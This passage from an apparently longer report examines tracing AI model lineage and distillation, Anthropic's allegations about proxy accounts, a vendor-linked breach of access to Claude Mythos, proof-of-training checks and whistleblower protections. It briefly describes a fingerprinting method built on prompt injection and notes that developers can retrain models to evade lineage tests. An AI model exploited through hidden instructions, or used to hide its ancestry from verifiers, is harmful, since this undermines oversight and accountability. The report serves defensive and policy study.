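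The summary is much less useful for finding a sponsor than it is to a newspaper checking whether a company copied its articles, because companies filling in the template are not asked who commissioned a private dataset or why. The summary also would not cover the model in the invented chain, which is not general-purpose.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

If the records are missing or false, an investigator can compare the suspect model with possible ancestors. Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task, usually leaves much of the parent's behaviour intact. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, devised a test that needs only the ability to send prompts to the models:

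1. Choose random short prompts whose next word is hard to predict.
2. Count how often the suspect and the possible parent produce the same next token.
3. Count the same matches between the suspect and several unrelated "control" models.
4. Conclude that the suspect descends from the parent only if their agreement is significantly higher than with every control.

In an invented example, the suspect model matches the possible parent on 1,500 of 3,000 prompts (50%) and the closest control on 1,050 (35%). The difference is nearly twelve standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

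On more than 600 small models, with at most four billion parameters each, the test found 80–90% of the real descendants, and 90–95% of its positive findings were correct. But with only four random controls, fewer than 10% of positive findings were correct on the more varied of two collections of models. Using more prompts also made positive findings slightly less reliable, because the test began to detect resemblances between unrelated models. A statistically significant result shows that two models are unusually similar, but they could be similar because their developers used the same data.

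A test's benchmark error rates can mislead an investigator who uses it to search a large collection of models. Suppose a test flags 85% of the models descended from a particular model and 2% of unrelated ones. If only 10 of 1,000 models on a website are real descendants, the test will flag eight or nine of them and about 20 unrelated models. A positive result in such a search justifies asking the developer for its records, but not much more.

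Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, control false accusations more strictly. Models memorise examples from late in their training slightly better than earlier ones. Developers usually shuffle the examples, so an unrelated model should not show this pattern for somebody else's training order. A model that does show it probably descends from that training run. For all but six of the more than 40 fine-tuned models tested, the probability of so strong a pattern arising by chance was around one in 100 million or less.

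This test still works if two developers trained on the same data, as long as each shuffled it independently. But it requires the order of the original training examples, so developers have a strong reason to record it. A government could require them to deposit that record with an outside body, so that testing would not depend on their cooperation.

A model can also have several ancestors, because developers fine-tune models that others have already fine-tuned, or merge two models. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that produces a list of likely ancestors instead of a single name. When two of 50 candidates were true ancestors, the list included both in 96% of cases and averaged 2.1 names, so wrong names were rare. However, the mathematical guarantee limits the risk of omitting a true ancestor, not the risk of including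 a wrong one, which would matter more to a company whose model was wrongly listed.

Other tests suit different kinds of access. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) uses prompts designed to exploit models' tendency to follow instructions hidden in text. It reports high detection rates and almost no false positives on about 700 suspect models, but later models may lack this weakness. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' internal numbers, or weights, without running the models. An outsider can do this only if the developer has published the weights, but a regulator might be able to demand them.

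All these methods identify a parent model rather than a person. Anyone can download an open model, so its developer may have no connection with what others build from it. Developers who want to hide a model's ancestry can also retrain it to behave differently, and Nikolić and colleagues did not design their test to resist that.

### Identifying the model that supplied the answers

A distilled model learns from another model's answers, so the two need not share any weights. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, take answers from several possible "teacher" models and measure how much more probable they are under the suspect model than under an earlier version of it. The teacher whose answers show the largest increase is the likely source.

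In experiments with 19 distilled models and four possible teachers, this method identified the right teacher almost perfectly. Without the earlier version for comparison, probability alone identified the teacher for about 29% of the models taught by one of the four, and for none of the others. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which has an interest in detecting copies of its models. The method assumes a single teacher in the last stage of training, but real models may have learned from several.

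An investigator may also lack a suitable earlier version. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares only grammatical habits, such as how often an adjective and a noun follow an article. Its test correctly traced 12 public models to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, even though other groups had trained these models further since the distillation. When Rawat and colleagues' method used an "earlier" version that had already learned from R1, it identified only three of the 12 on mathematical prompts.

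The result is promising, but all 12 models had the same teacher and came from the same two distilled models, so they are not 12 independent successes. Jang and colleagues also warn that when their test identifies no teacher, the result means only that the current evidence supports none of the candidates. A company could not use such a result to prove that it had not copied anyone.

### Anthropic's allegations about proxy accounts

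The developer of the copied model can also find evidence in its customer logs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using Claude's answers to improve their own models. It alleged that they had generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in violation of Anthropic's terms and regional restrictions.

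Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which need not look unusual. Like the three cloud customers with one hidden sponsor, the accounts stood out only when viewed together. TechInformed reports that one proxy network, an intermediary that passed on requests for others, ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed this traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

Anthropic said it had linked the accounts through IP addresses, request metadata and information from other companies, and had traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers there. If so, that is better evidence than a lineage test for deciding whom to question, because it connects the activity to people. It would still not establish who at the company ordered the work.

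The allegations are one company's account of its competitors, and outsiders cannot inspect the logs. Anthropic calls distillation legitimate and says developers routinely distil their own models. Fortune (2026) discussed how hard it is to separate the alleged conduct from standard industry practice. The allegation of fraudulent accounts is easier to judge than the complaint about copying, because it does not depend on that distinction. An independent examiner could check a sample of the logs and apply the distillation tests to later models from the three companies.

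### Access to Claude Mythos through a vendor

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive cybersecurity work, because it considered the model too dangerous for general release. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a small group in a private online forum gained access to the model on the day of the announcement. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration as proof.

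Fortune (2026) reported that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location partly from information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, which supplies AI training services. Two suppliers therefore seem to have contributed to the breach, and neither needed to know about the other.

Anthropic said it was investigating access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". The Next Web reported that the company had found no evidence that the access extended beyond that environment. Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, recorded Anthropic's statement that it had revoked the access.

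Bloomberg's source said that the group had not used the model for cybersecurity. That may be true, but an investigator could confirm it only from the usage logs. An investigator would also have learned very little here from a company name in the "who received" column of a custody record. The column should therefore list the individuals with access at each vendor, and the developer should compare that list with the accounts in use.

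### Proof of training

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a way for an honest developer to convince an outside verifier that particular data produced a particular model. The developer hands over the data in the order it was used, the training code and settings, and copies of the model saved at intervals. It also commits in advance to the random choices made during training, so that it cannot select convenient ones later.

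The verifier can then repeat the training between two saved copies and see whether the result matches. Repeating all of it would take as much computation as the original training, so the verifier repeats a random sample of segments. Repeating five of 100 segments gives a 5% chance of catching a single false one, but about a 68% chance of catching at least one if 20 are false. Another check takes less computation and relies on models' temporary memory of recent data. A saved copy should do unusually well on the examples recorded as used just before it was saved, and if it doesn't, the developer may not have used them. In the experiments, checks caught many kinds of false record, although a few undeclared examples are harder to detect than a large undeclared dataset.

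Checking the record against Shavit's chip snapshots would make it harder to leave a whole training run out of the record. The verifier needs access to valuable data in both cases, so developers would want strict confidentiality.

Such a proof could have shown whether OpenAI had trained a given model on the FrontierMath problems, but not whether it had used scores on them to choose between designs, since that use would not appear in the final model's training data.

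A sponsor's intent is even harder to establish. The same virus sequences, code and settings could produce a model for designing vaccines or for designing a weapon, and the proof would be identical. The proof would not identify the ministry either, because the ministry contributed no data or code. Investigators would need the contract, the funding decision and any instructions about how to use the results. A proof can still make a false explanation harder to maintain, for example if a developer claims to have built a vaccine model but trained it mostly on data about how viruses spread through the air.

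### Protection for contractors' staff who speak up

People who worked on a project can sometimes provide information missing from the records. A labeller may notice an alarming instruction, or a tester may see a result that never reaches the client. Whether the law protects them when they disclose it often depends on who employs them.

California's 2025 frontier AI Act protects some of a developer's employees when they report catastrophic dangers or violations of the Act to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer at an outside testing firm would not be protected, because the engineer is not the developer's employee. SB 1047, which was vetoed, would also have protected contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who worked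 on such risks.

| Law or bill | Which contractors it covers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| California's 2025 Act | None | Covers only certain employees of the developer |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | Contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers working on critical risks | Never became law |
| New York's general whistleblower law | Individuals working as independent contractors | A vendor's own employees may have no claim against the vendor's client |
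| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US Senate bill of 2025 | Independent contractors, as introduced | Protects nobody unless Congress passes it |
| US laws on federal contracts and grants | Staff of contractors, subcontractors, grantees and subgrantees | Need a connection with federal money; exclude intelligence agencies' work |
| EU whistleblower directive | Self-employed people, and staff of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers | The report must concern a breach of EU law that the directive covers |

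American whistleblower laws on federal contracts and grants suit outsourced research well because they protect staff several steps below the agency. These staff can report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety to an inspector general or a member of Congress, among others. But the laws exclude the intelligence agencies, so they would not have helped a researcher who discovered that the CIA was behind a grant.

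The EU directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It is the broadest of these laws for a vendor's staff, but the AI Act has exclusions, so an engineer who reported a dangerous military model might not be reporting a breach of the Act.

A client can also punish a contractor without dismissing anyone, by ending the contract or asking the vendor to move one person to another project. The EU directive counts early termination of a contract for goods or services as a form of retaliation, which is sensible for work that depends on renewals.

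Employers reasonably worry that a labeller who sees only a fragment of a project may misunderstand it, and that a public accusation could expose dangerous details. A confidential report to a regulator with technical staff largely avoids both problems. Even without legislation, sponsors can use a flow-down clause to give every supplier's staff the same reporting line as the sponsor's own employees, and to state that no confidentiality agreement prevents a report to the authorities.
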